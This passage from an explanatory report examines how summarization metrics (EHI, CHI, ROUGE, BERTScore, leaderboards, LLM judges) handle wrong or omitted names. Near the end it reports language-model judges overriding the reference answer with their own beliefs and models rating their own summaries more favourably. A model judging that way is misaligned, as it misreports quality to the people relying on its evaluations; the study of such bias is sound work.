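where e is about 2.718. The 2025 paper describes the five terms only in words. The same three researchers published formulas for them in September 2026 (Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*):

| Term | What it should measure | Printed formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF, extractiveness | Names in all three texts | 3 × N(S ∩ R ∩ G) / (N(S) + N(R) + N(G)) | 0.33 | 0.20 |
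| PH, positive hallucination | Names in the summary and the reference but not the source | 2 × N(R ∩ G) / (N(R) + N(G)) | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| NH, negative hallucination | Names in the summary only | (N(G) − N(R ∩ G) − N(S ∩ G) + N(S ∩ R ∩ G)) / N(G) | 0.25 | 0 |
| OF, over-focus | Source names that the summary includes and the reference doesn't | 2 × N(S ∩ G) / (N(S) + N(G)) | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| LF, lost focus | Reference names missing from the summary | (N(R) − N(S ∩ R) + N(S ∩ R ∩ G)) / (N(R) + N(G)) | 0.25 | 0.20 |

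For A, the two good terms add up to e^0.50 + e^0.33 = 3.04 and the three error terms to 4.10, so the index is 3.04 / 7.14 = 0.43. For B, the sums are 2.71 and 3.42, and the index is 2.71 / 6.13 = 0.44. B, the vaguer summary, again scores higher, although the index is supposed to penalize omissions.

The lost-focus term is one reason. In the 2025 paper, Katwe and colleagues describe it as a penalty for summaries that "omit important entities present in the input". The 2026 description is similar but counts names in the reference summary that are missing from the generated one. But when every name in the reference is also in the source, as here, N(R) and N(S ∩ R) cancel out, and the numerator is the number of reference names that the summary *kept*. A summary that keeps none of them gets a penalty of 0, and one that keeps exactly those four gets 0.50.

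This is probably a mistake in the formula and not a deliberate change, because the 2026 paper's lost-focus term for relations between names does grow with the number of omissions. However, the entity version isn't an isolated misprint, since *A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization* (Katwe, Balabantaray and colleagues, 2026) uses an equivalent numerator for relations.

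The over-focus term has a similar fault. It should count only the source names missing from the reference, such as "major bleeding", but the printed formula counts every source name in the summary. The formula equals the F1 of source precision and source recall, so a summary whose names match the source better gets a larger penalty.

The next table shows the effect of changing lost focus to count the missing reference names, and then of also changing over-focus to count only the names that are not in the reference. The denominators stay the same.

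| Names in the summary | EHI as printed | Lost focus corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference's four names | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Summary A | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Summary B | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Four invented names | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

Correcting lost focus is enough to put A ahead of B. The scale is still hard to read, because an error term of zero adds e^0, or 1, to the denominator. Even if the source, reference and summary all contain exactly the same names, the printed formula gives only 0.50. If each term could vary freely from 0 to 1, the index would stay between 0.20 and 0.64. The 2025 paper states that the index equals 1 when the three error terms are zero, but the formula then gives a value between 0.40 and 0.64.

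Many published scores lie outside this range. The 2025 paper reports scores of 0.0 before training and gives an example with 0.12. One example in *CHI* has an EHI of 0.92, and the framework for relations reports 0.95 to 0.96 for reference summaries, for which the printed formula gives about 0.5. At least some of the scores must come from a different calculation. But another example in *CHI*, a medical summary with fabricated conditions, has an EHI of 0.298, which matches the formula's result when every name is invented.

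In their 2025 results, Katwe and colleagues also report a strong inverse correlation between EHI and the F1 of names after training, and present it as good news. Both scores should rise as a summary improves, so an inverse correlation would mean that summaries rated better on one tend to be rated worse on the other. Until the formula and the published scores match, the separate counts are safer than EHI for evaluating or training a summarizer.

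### The composite index and human ratings

The Composite Hallucination Index (CHI) combines EHI with an index for relations (RHI) and one for quantities (QHI):

CHI = 3 / (1/EHI + 1/RHI + 1/QHI)

The combined score is the harmonic mean of the EHI, RHI and QHI, which one low value pulls down more than it would an ordinary average. In one example, a summary attributes a study of aspirin to Johns Hopkins University when the source says the Mayo Clinic. Katwe and colleagues report an EHI of 0.28, an RHI of 0.82 and a QHI of 0.95. The ordinary average of these scores is 0.68, but their harmonic mean is 0.51.

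The other two indices cover errors that a count of names misses. RHI compares combinations of subject, verb and object, so it can in principle detect a misplaced name. QHI compares numbers and accepts any number within 5% of the right one. That tolerance allows for rounding in a news story, but it would also accept an AUROC of 0.81 in place of 0.84.

To validate CHI, Katwe and colleagues used SummEval, a collection of 100 news articles with summaries by 16 systems. Three experts had rated each summary for consistency with the source, coherence, fluency and relevance. Katwe and colleagues averaged each system's human ratings and automatic scores over all 100 articles, then calculated the rank correlation between the two. MiniCheck, in the last row, is a program that judges whether the source supports each sentence.

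| Score | Correlation with the average of the four ratings | Correlation with consistency only |
|---|---|---|
| CHI | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| EHI | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| RHI | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| MiniCheck | 0.41 | 0.35 |

CHI has the highest correlation with the average rating, but coherence and fluency make up half of that average, and they have little to do with whether the names are right. Of the four ratings, consistency is the closest to what CHI is supposed to measure, and on consistency CHI does worse than MiniCheck and much worse than its own relation index.

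Sixteen systems are also a small sample. A rough 95% interval around a correlation of 0.66 runs from 0.2 to 0.9, so the lead over ROUGE could easily be chance. Some published values of EHI can't come from the printed formula, so the correlations may not apply to a program written from the paper.

CHI is of little use for checking individual summaries. Its correlation with the consistency ratings across the 1,600 summaries was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for ROUGE-L and 0.38 for MiniCheck. The test was hard for every score because 81.6% of the summaries had the top consistency rating, but CHI still did worse than ROUGE-L, which only measures word overlap. All the articles were news stories, so the results don't show how well CHI works on scientific papers.

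### Why ROUGE and BERTScore barely register a wrong name

Researchers usually report ROUGE, and often BERTScore, when they compare summarizers. Both metrics compare the generated summary with a reference summary, and neither treats names differently from other words unless the user adds weights.

ROUGE-1 counts shared words and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighboring words. Recall divides the matches by the number of words or pairs in the reference, precision divides them by the number in the generated summary, and F1 combines the two. The table shows F1 after small changes to the 15-word reference summary, with each string between spaces counted as one word.

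| Change to the reference summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| "Reached" becomes "achieved" | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| "MIMIC-IV" becomes "eICU" | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| "MIMIC-IV" becomes "hospital records" | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Warfarin and apixaban change places | 1.00 | 0.93 |

Naming the wrong database lowers ROUGE-1 exactly as much as using a harmless synonym. The vague phrase lowers it slightly more, because it adds a word that the reference lacks. Swapping the drugs doesn't change the score. The penalty for one wrong name is smaller in a longer summary. In a 220-word abstract, replacing a one-word name lowers ROUGE-1 by 1/220, or less than half a percentage point.

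Common words matter more to such scores because they occur more often. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020) found that substituting the word "people" throughout a set of texts lowered ROUGE by less than 0.4 points. Dropping the article "a" lowered it much more, though this changes the meaning far less. Most specialist names are rarer than "people", so replacing one everywhere would probably affect the average score even less.

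BERTScore was meant to recognize paraphrases that ROUGE misses. As Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, define it, the program first has a language model turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. It then matches each token with the most similar one in the other text. For a reference of k tokens, the recall version is

R_BERT = (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_k) / k,

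where m is the highest cosine similarity between a reference token's vector and any vector in the generated summary. The precision version does the same from the other side, and the usual score is the F1 of the two.

This works well for paraphrases, but two names of the same type often appear in similar contexts and can have similar vectors. Suppose "eICU" has a similarity of 0.80 to "MIMIC-IV", each word is one token, and the other 14 tokens match perfectly. The score is then (14 + 0.80) / 15 = 0.99. The wrong name loses only 0.20 on its own token, and averaging over 15 tokens reduces that loss to about 0.01.

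BERTScore has an option that gives rare tokens more weight. A token that occurs in one of 1,000 reference summaries gets a weight of 6.9, and one that occurs in half of them gets 0.7. This increases the penalty for a wrong name, but the penalty is still small if the wrong name's vector is similar to the right name's.

In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) measured the effect on real summaries. They inserted errors in names into 500 of XSum's reference summaries and scored the results against the source articles rather than against another summary. The last column gives the scores for a random summary of a different article.

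| Score, out of 100 | No inserted error | One wrong name | Three wrong names | Unrelated summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 10.61 | 10.49 | 10.33 | 5.44 |
| BERTScore | 83.76 | 83.53 | 83.21 | 80.08 |

BERTScore and ROUGE-1 both fell steadily as the number of wrong names rose, but one wrong name moved BERTScore only 6% of the way from its value for the original summary to its value for an unrelated one, and ROUGE-1 only 2%. Differences this small can show up in an average over hundreds of summaries, but they can't show whether a particular summary contains a wrong name. In 250 machine-written XSum summaries with real errors, Gabriel and colleagues found a correlation of −0.17 between BERTScore and the level of error. For ROUGE-1 the correlation was 0.07, which is close to zero and in the wrong direction.

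A wrong word can even raise the score. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" increased BERTScore by 0.28%. This example came from a search for changes that BERTScore fails to penalize, so it doesn't show how often such increases occur.

More errors have a larger but still modest effect. *Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-4o changed a few words in every sentence of human-written film summaries to make it false. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, fell from 100 to 82, and BERTScore fell to 92. A score based on splitting the summary into separate facts and checking each one against the script fell from 95 to 41. The changes weren't limited to names, but the test shows why a high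 BERTScore is no evidence that a summary is accurate.

These scores are poor at detecting omissions too. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) reports that none of the reference-based scores it tested could reliably distinguish partial summaries from complete ones. Most of the scores also changed with the length of the text. A rise in ROUGE or BERTScore therefore doesn't show that a summarizer keeps more names.

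### Which scores to report together

Every report on names should include one score for invention and one for omission. The best pair depends on whether there are reference summaries and on what the reader has to decide.

| Purpose | Score for invented names | Score for missing names |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing summarizers when good reference summaries exist | Source precision | Reference recall |
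| Comparing summarizers without reference summaries | Source precision | Source recall, on the same sources and at the same length |
| Estimating how many summaries need correction | Share with at least one unsupported name | Share with at least one required name missing |

Source precision and reference recall are 0.75 and 0.50 for A, and 1.00 and 0.25 for B, which shows that A invents more names and B omits more. Unlike target precision, source precision doesn't penalize A for mentioning major bleeding. If a table has room for only one number, the F1 of source precision and reference recall is a good choice. For names, it is 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. Katwe and colleagues use this combination for relations.

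For the last pair, someone has to decide which names are required, such as a trial's drug, comparator and main metric. A summarizer that always wrote sentences like B would then score 0% for unsupported names and close to 100% for missing ones.

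## Judging names the source does not support

When a program flags a name that the source doesn't contain, someone still has to decide whether the name is an error, because it may be correct and may even help the reader. Names that appear in the source but are misplaced in the summary usually are errors, but the program never flags them.

### How often unsupported names are true

Cao and colleagues extracted 2,838 names, including dates and numbers, from 800 of BART's summaries of BBC articles in XSum. Annotators first checked whether the article supported each name. If it didn't, they searched Wikipedia and Google, and counted the name as false if they found nothing to confirm or refute it.

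| Label | Names | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 1,921 | 67.7% | "Edinburgh Zoo", which the article mentions |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% | "Cardiff", for the location of a park that the article calls only Marl Park |
| Unsupported and false or unverifiable | 421 | 14.8% | "Waverley", the wrong name for a café in Sydney |
| Misplaced | 55 | 1.9% | "Swansea", a dead man's home city, given as the site of the power station where searchers found his body |

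About half of the unsupported names (51%) were true, though source precision would count them all as errors. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.81 on a sample of 800 names.

The proportion is probably lower for scientific papers. BBC stories concern people and places that other websites also describe, and BART had learned from XSum which facts reporters tend to add. A dataset that a laboratory collected for its own study may be described only in the paper, so an annotator who followed the same rule would have to mark an unsupported statement about it as false.

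### Comparing a name's probability with and without the source

Looking up hundreds of names by hand is slow, so Cao and colleagues built a program that estimates which ones are true. It calculates how probable a name is at its position in the summary, first without the source and then with it:

prior = P(name | rest of the summary)

posterior = P(name | rest of the summary, source)

Cao and colleagues used the original BART model for the prior. For the posterior, they trained another copy of BART to fill in hidden names in reference summaries, with the article as input.

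They reasoned that a source shouldn't make a false name much more probable. The article in the Cardiff example, about an abandoned chameleon, mentions Marl Park and RSPCA Cymru, an animal charity whose name contains the Welsh word for Wales. These clues might raise the probability of "Cardiff" from 0.02 to 0.60 (invented numbers), even though the article never names the city. In the real data, the posterior probability averaged 0.76 for supported names, 0.60 for unsupported names that were true, and 0.13 for unsupported names that were false.

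To classify a new name, the program finds the 20 labeled names most similar to it and takes the most common label among them. It compares names by their prior, their posterior and whether they occur in the source. Cao and colleagues tested this against two simpler rules. The first, word overlap, treats every name missing from the source as both unsupported and false. The second does so only if the name's prior is also higher than its posterior.

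| Method | Accuracy on whether the source supports the name | Accuracy on whether the name is true |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 92.9% | 81.3% |
| Prior higher than posterior | 74.2% | 84.5% |
| Cao and colleagues' program | 93.1% | 91.0% |

For the first decision, the probabilities add almost nothing to a simple search for the name. They help much more with the second, but comparing the program with word overlap makes it look better than it is. Cao and colleagues left the misplaced names out of the test, and 85% of the remaining names in their data were true. A program that called every name true would therefore be correct about 85% of the time, which is better than word overlap and only six points below their program.

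The program does worst on false names. When it sorted names into supported, true but unsupported, and false, it identified only 56% of the false ones, and 71% of the names it labeled false were actually false. An editor could use it to decide which names to look up first, but would still need to look up all of them.

It would probably do worse on scientific text. Many of the true names apparently got a high posterior because the model had been trained on similar stories in XSum, but a method that a paper has just introduced has no earlier coverage to train on.

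### Whether a summary should add true facts

Cao and colleagues argue that true additions can improve a summary. One article referred only to "Mr Juncker", and BART's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". Readers who don't follow European politics need that information. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) also accept that readers often value such additions. In *FaithBench*, their collection of model-written summaries with human labels, they call an addition "benign" if it is clearly absent from the source but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it.

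The opposing argument is that a summary should report what its source contains. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that says "water is odorless" is true but misreports the passage. Someone reading a summary of one paper usually wants to know what that paper found, and can't tell which details the summarizer added from memory.

For scientific summaries, it helps to separate facts about the world from facts about the study. If a summary of the invented bleeding abstract adds that apixaban is sold as Eliquis, readers can confirm it in any drug reference, and a patient may recognize the brand name. If it adds that the patients were treated at Stanford, readers can confirm that only in the paper. An unsupported name in a statement about the study should count as an error even if it is right, because it was a guess. Background facts are acceptable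 in a summary for lay readers if the wording keeps them apart from the findings. They are better left out when someone will copy details from the summary into a review or database.

People often disagree about these cases. Bao and colleagues had 11 annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, label 660 summaries by ten models from 2024. The labels included "benign", "unwanted" for clear errors and "questionable" for disputed cases. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.75 for summaries that were either fully supported or clearly wrong. It fell to 0.58 when the comparison also included benign cases, which were grouped with the supported summaries, and questionable cases, which formed a separate class. Both figures date from after the annotators had discussed their differences. In the first round, when they worked alone, agreement was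 sometimes as low as 0.

The choice of rule can change which summarizer looks best. GPT-4o had the lowest error rate of the ten models when only unwanted content counted, but GPT-3.5 Turbo had the lowest when questionable and benign additions counted too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from fourth place, with errors in 49% of its summaries, to a tie for seventh, with errors in 84%. The rates are high because Bao and colleagues chose passages on which automatic detectors had disagreed.

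### Catching misplaced names

To catch a summary that swaps the results for warfarin and apixaban, a program has to compare statements instead of lists of names. An entailment model can do this by estimating whether one text follows from another. The abstract gives an AUROC of 0.84 for warfarin, so the model should give a low score to the statement that apixaban had 0.84.

Some early checkers compared single sentences of the source and summary, so they had trouble verifying a statement that combined facts from several source sentences. "The network trained on MIMIC-IV reached an AUROC of 0.84 for warfarin" is correct, but the database and the result are in different sentences of the abstract. Later checkers compare longer passages. According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), entailment-based checkers can now detect coarse errors such as a substituted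 name, but still have trouble with changed quantities and reversed causes.

In a second method, the program turns a statement in the summary into a question whose answer is a name, such as "For which drug did the network reach an AUROC of 0.84?" It answers the question once from the summary and once from the source. Here the answers are apixaban and warfarin, so the program reports an error. This method can fail if the question is ambiguous, if either answer is wrong, or if the program doesn't recognize two spellings of the same name.

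Early question-based checkers correlated poorly with human ratings of factuality on XSum. Cao and colleagues list results for two collections of summaries. The checker QAGS had correlations of −0.02 and 0.18, and another, FEQA, had 0.02 in the only collection with a result. ROUGE-1, which does not check facts, had 0.16 and 0.13. Cao and colleagues' own program had the highest correlations, 0.18 and 0.27, but these are also weak.

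The third method is to have a general language model judge whether the source supports the summary. In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) compared such judges with smaller models trained to detect hallucinations. In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a model writes its answer from documents found by a search. The scores below are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of good summaries a checker accepts and the share of flawed ones it flags. Guessing would score 50%.

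| Checker | Older fine-tuned summarizers (AggreFact) | Language models (RAGTruth) | Meeting summaries (TofuEval) | Difficult cases (FaithBench) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, a small detector | 76.6% | 64.4% | 69.4% | 52.6% | 65.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, a larger detector | 79.9% | 79.4% | 78.8% | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 79.3% | 81.6% | 70.1% | 66.6% | 74.4% |
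| o3-mini as judge | 82.6% | 83.2% | 75.6% | 63.3% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 80.4% | 85.1% | 81.6% | 62.5% | 77.4% |

The large language models did best on average, though the larger detector came close. HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o may look worse on FaithBench than they should, because Bao and colleagues used both to choose its difficult passages. Splitting each summary into separate claims raised HHEM-2.1-Open's score on FaithBench from 52.6% to 66.7%, but raised its average over the four collections by only about one point.

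These scores cover every kind of unsupported statement, so they don't show how many misplaced names a checker would catch. Anyone using a checker to find them can test it by swapping two names in each of several correct summaries and counting how many of the altered summaries it flags. This will probably overstate how well it catches real errors, since Cao and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that artificial errors differ a lot from the ones summarizers make.

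Tamber and colleagues improved the judges with FaithJudge, a method that gives the judge other summaries of the same article in which people have already marked the errors. With nine such examples, o3-mini's balanced accuracy on FaithBench was 84%, while the best result without examples was 69%. The method is practical for comparing many summarizers on a fixed set of articles, but much less useful for checking one summary of a new paper, because someone would first have to annotate other summaries of that paper.

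Even this judge would raise many false alarms in ordinary use. It flagged 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted content (81%) and 27 of the 203 fully supported ones (13%). If 100 of 1,000 summaries contained an error, a judge with these rates would flag 81 of them and 120 of the 900 good ones, so about 60% of its alarms would be false. Most summaries are easier to judge than FaithBench's, so the real proportion may be lower.

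FaithJudge was also poor at recognizing true additions. When Tamber and colleagues gave it "benign" as a possible label, it applied that label to only 10 of the 84 summaries that people had called benign. It labeled 51 of the others fully supported and 23 unwanted. A person still has to distinguish background from study details.

### Judges that rely on their own knowledge

A language-model judge may also rely on what it remembers instead of the text it is given. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this with 13 judges that graded answers to factual questions. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to mark the candidate correct if it matched the reference. Lee and colleagues then replaced the reference answers with wrong ones. If the original answer was the goalkeeper Gianluigi Buffon, the new one might be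 Jens Lehmann, and a judge that followed its instructions would accept Lehmann and reject Buffon.

The table shows how accurately five of the judges graded answers to science questions when the replacement was another answer of the same type, chosen at random. Half of the candidates matched the reference, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Judge | Original reference | Replaced reference |
|---|---|---|
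| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 99.0% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% |

The judges did worst when the candidate answer matched the replacement reference, often rejecting it wrongly. When the replacement matched what the judge believed, the loss of accuracy almost disappeared, so the judges understood the task. Detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning prompts didn't solve the problem. But GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than three percentage points on each of the four sets of questions, so the weakness may be much smaller in current models.

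Lee and colleagues studied question answering, where the reference is a bare name with no explanation. A judge has far more reason to accept an unexpected result when it comes from a paper. The effect was also smaller when the replacement was plausible, with GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions falling by 22 points instead of 49.

The same habit could still matter for summaries. Steen and Markert found that summarizers sometimes restored a famous person's real first name after it had been changed in the article. A judge that has also memorized the real name might accept it and miss the error. This risk is probably highest for papers whose results contradict common belief, and a judge's accuracy on ordinary news articles wouldn't reveal it.

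### Human and model summaries in 2026

In June 2026, Liu and colleagues compared human-written summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. The sources were Chinese novels, research papers, groups of news articles, recorded scientific talks and European Union laws. For 1,820 of them, three people each rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them.

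The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than each model's for informativeness and for faithfulness to the source. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.13 to 0.25 points higher than people for coherence. A reader who judges a summary by how smoothly it reads may therefore prefer the less informative one. Informativeness is the rating most likely to fall when a summarizer omits names, but Liu and colleagues did not count names, so the gap doesn't measure how many the models omitted.

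Liu and colleagues also had four automatic methods split each summary into separate claims and check them. In the main test, a claim could find support in the source or on the web, and the human summaries scored highest. When the source was the only permitted evidence, people kept their lead on four of the five kinds of text. For research papers, which Liu and colleagues paired with news articles for the general public, the ranking reversed:

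| Writer | Average score with the paper as the only evidence |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.752 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.751 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.748 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.729 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.724 |
| People | 0.689 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the source-only check penalized science writers for adding correct background. The models were also invited to explain technical terms, but they kept closer to the paper. This explanation fits the results, but the web check may also favor the human texts because they are published news articles, and a search for evidence could find the same article or copies of it.

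The check that includes the web is fairer for news stories, because it accepts useful context. But when a summary should report only what one paper found, the models' higher source-only scores are an advantage.

Models also served as judges in this study and tended to favor their own work. Human summaries led Claude Opus 4.6 in faithfulness by an average of 0.49 points when each model's ratings of its own summaries were excluded, and by 0.26 when they were included. Anyone who uses a language model to check summaries should therefore choose one that did not write them.

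### What the hallucination leaderboards measure

The best-known public comparison of unsupported content in summaries is a leaderboard from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations. Vectara has each model summarize more than 7,700 articles from fields such as medicine, law and technology. It tells the models not to infer or use outside knowledge, so even true information counts as an error if the model added it. Vectara's own detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and anything below 0.5 counts as hallucinated.

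Vectara also runs a leaderboard based on FaithJudge, which covers summaries, answers to questions, and overviews of structured data. The figures below date from November 2025.

| Leaderboard | Model | Outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| HHEM | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% |
| HHEM | Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | more than 10% each |
| HHEM | Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% |
| FaithJudge | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% |
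| FaithJudge | GPT-4.1 | 11.9% |
| FaithJudge | GPT-4o | 15.9% |
| FaithJudge | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.1% |

These rates are a year old and don't cover today's leading models, so the current rankings are a better guide for choosing a summarizer. The two leaderboards' rates aren't comparable because their tasks and detectors differ. Both sets of rates cover all unsupported content, and the share caused by names is unknown.

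The detectors' mistakes affect the rates as well. If a detector catches 60% of flawed summaries and wrongly flags 2% of good ones, a model with errors in 10% of its summaries would have a measured rate of

0.60 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 7.8%.

The commercial HHEM's real error rates may be quite different from these invented ones. Outsiders can't easily check them on the leaderboard's articles, which Vectara keeps private. Keeping the articles private makes it harder for developers to train a model on the test, but it also leaves outsiders relying on a company that profits from concern about hallucinations.

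A summary of a full scientific paper is probably more likely to contain an error than the overall rates suggest. On the HHEM leaderboard, models did consistently worse on complex articles than on simple ones, and error rates generally rose with article length.

Neither leaderboard's rate penalizes omissions. Vectara excludes refusals from its hallucination rate but reports how often each model answers, so readers can see whether a model avoids errors by declining difficult articles. It also reports average summary length, which can reveal very short summaries. But neither figure would show that a summarizer had replaced the name of every drug, dataset and metric with a vague phrase.

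## Judging which missing names matter

*COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) points out that a checker can search the source for each name in a summary, but that an omitted name leaves nothing to search for. To find omissions, the checker must first decide which names in the source belonged in the summary.

Most names in a text don't belong in its summary. Lin and Zeldes (2025), in *GUM-SAGE*, collected five one-sentence summaries of each of 213 English texts and counted how many of the five mentioned each person, place, object or idea in the text. The 18 academic texts, of about 1,000 words each, mentioned 181 such things on average, and only 6.3% of them (about 11) appeared in any summary. A program that reported everything missing from a summary would flag about 170 things per academic text that none of the five summaries included. Academic texts are an extreme case,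 but *Expect the Unexpected?* (2026), which uses a later version of the collection, still reports that about 84.5% of the things mentioned across all kinds of text appear in no summary.

Language models have also been poor at noticing gaps. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models by giving them a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, then asking which lines were missing. The best model had an average F1 of 71%, and GPT-4o had 42%. Three of the models scored close to 99.5% at finding foreign lines inserted into poems, but only 30%, 33% and 74% at finding lines removed from them. Current models probably do better, but it is still safer to ask about one name at a time ("Does the summary mention apixaban?") than to ask what is missing. Even when GPT-4o only had to match names, it did worse when Lin and Zeldes gave it all of a text's entities at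 once, so they gave it 15 to 20 at a time.

To ask about one name at a time, the checker needs a list of required names. There are four main ways to draw one up:

| Basis for the list | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Names in reference summaries | At least one human summary of the same text | Another writer might have chosen other names |
| A checklist for the type of text | Agreement on what such a summary must contain | It misses names that matter only in this paper |
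| Questions a reader would ask | People who know or can imagine the reader | Different people ask different questions |
| Salience learned from past summaries | Thousands of texts with human summaries | The model learns past writers' omissions too |

### Names in reference summaries

Reference recall depends on one writer's choices, whereas Lin and Zeldes's method uses several summaries to score each name from 0 to 5. *What makes an entity salient in discourse?* (2025) explains that one summary may miss something important or include something minor by chance, but the others are unlikely to repeat the mistake.

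A checker could use these scores as weights:

weighted recall = total score of the names kept / total score of all names

Suppose five people summarize the bleeding abstract. All five mention major bleeding, four mention warfarin, four apixaban, three AUROC, three the artificial neural network and one MIMIC-IV, for a total of 20 mentions. A summary that omits only apixaban scores 16/20 = 0.80, and one that omits only MIMIC-IV scores 19/20 = 0.95. This weighting suits most readers, but not one who needs to know which database the study used.

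Adding more summaries doesn't help if they share a bias. In most of Lin and Zeldes's collection, language models wrote four of the five summaries, and *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from different companies largely agree on what to include. If they all tend to drop the names of datasets, the score will make datasets look unimportant.

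Human-written reference summaries can be incomplete too. In *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, Abiola, Nepogodiev and colleagues (2026) scored the original abstracts of 651 surgical trials for completeness, and the average was 9.06 out of 25. If an abstract doesn't name the comparator, comparing a generated summary with it won't show that the summary omits the comparator too.

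### Checklists for each type of text

A checklist already exists for medical trials. CONSORT is a set of standards for reporting randomized trials, and *CONSORT for Reporting Randomized Controlled Trials in Journal and Conference Abstracts* lists the minimum an abstract should contain, including the trial's objectives, design, participants and interventions. Its developers surveyed experts, then settled the list at a meeting of 26 trial researchers, statisticians, epidemiologists and editors. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* justifies the requirement partly because some health professionals can't get the full report. The same reasoning applies to a machine-written summary that someone reads instead of the paper.

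*Trial Files*, a study of model-written trial summaries for clinicians, used a shorter list for one of its checks: sample size, population, intervention, comparator, primary outcome, blinding and placebo. In another check, a trial characteristic counted as accurate only if the summary included it and got it right, so a missing comparator was scored the same as a wrong one.

For computing papers, the four entity types in *SciREX* plus the result itself make a good list. *SciREX* treats task, method, dataset and metric as one unit, because a dataset can serve several tasks and each task can have its own metric. A checker should therefore look for the whole combination:

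| Item | In the bleeding abstract |
|---|---|
| Task | Predicting major bleeding |
| Method | Artificial neural network |
| Dataset | MIMIC-IV |
| Metric | AUROC |
| Result | 0.84 for warfarin, 0.71 for apixaban |

The two drugs appear only in the last row. Someone who ticks off "result" after seeing 0.84 will not notice that apixaban is missing, so a paper like this also needs the population item from the trial list, with a separate entry for the patients on each drug.

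A checklist is quick and applies the same standard to every summary, but vague words can seem to satisfy it. "Treatment regimen" can be counted as naming the intervention, although Joseph and colleagues' rater found that it told the reader almost nothing. A checklist also can't anticipate a detail that matters in only one paper, such as the gene variant in the trial of dietary advice.

### Questions a reader would ask

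In *INFOLOSSQA*, Trienes, Joseph and colleagues (2024) judged lost information by the reader's needs. They had GPT-4 rewrite 104 abstracts of randomized trials in plain language. Three annotators, all majoring in linguistics, compared each rewrite with the original while imagining a patient who could benefit from understanding the trial. For each loss that might matter to this patient, they wrote a question that the plain version answered vaguely or not at all, then answered it from the original. Two annotators worked on each abstract, and the project produced 1,000 question-answer pairs.

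Trienes and colleagues classed 25.9% of the losses as deletions, where the information is gone, and 74.1% as oversimplifications, where the wording is too vague to convey the original meaning. When the lost information is a name, these correspond to plain omission and vague substitution. Oversimplification was probably so common because the plain versions were almost as long as the abstracts (271 tokens on average, against 312), which gave GPT-4 room to mention nearly everything in some form. Much shorter summaries would probably have more deletions.

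One abstract shows both kinds of loss. It concerned arm-cranking, which is like pedaling with the hands, combined with electrical stimulation of the leg muscles. "Acute/chronic" exercise of this kind improved the function of the brachial artery, the main artery of the upper arm, more than arm-cranking alone. GPT-4 wrote that the combination "can improve arm function more". The summary omits "acute/chronic", so readers don't learn that the finding covers both single and repeated sessions. "Arm function" also suggests strength or movement, but the researchers measured how far the artery widens.

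The Methods sections of the abstracts accounted for 41.7% of the losses and the conclusions for only 3.5%. Trienes and colleagues also sorted 120 of the questions by topic. About 14% asked which tools or procedures the researchers used to measure the outcome, while 4% asked about the new treatment. The answer to a question about measurement is often a name. In an example from Trienes and colleagues' instructions to the models, the Short IBD Questionnaire, a standard set of questions for people with inflammatory bowel disease, becomes "a survey", and the Partial Mayo Score, which measures how active the disease is, is left out.

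The 1,000 questions cover every kind of information, including reasons, numbers and procedures. Trienes and colleagues did not count names separately, so 74.1% is not the share of lost names that turned into vague phrases.

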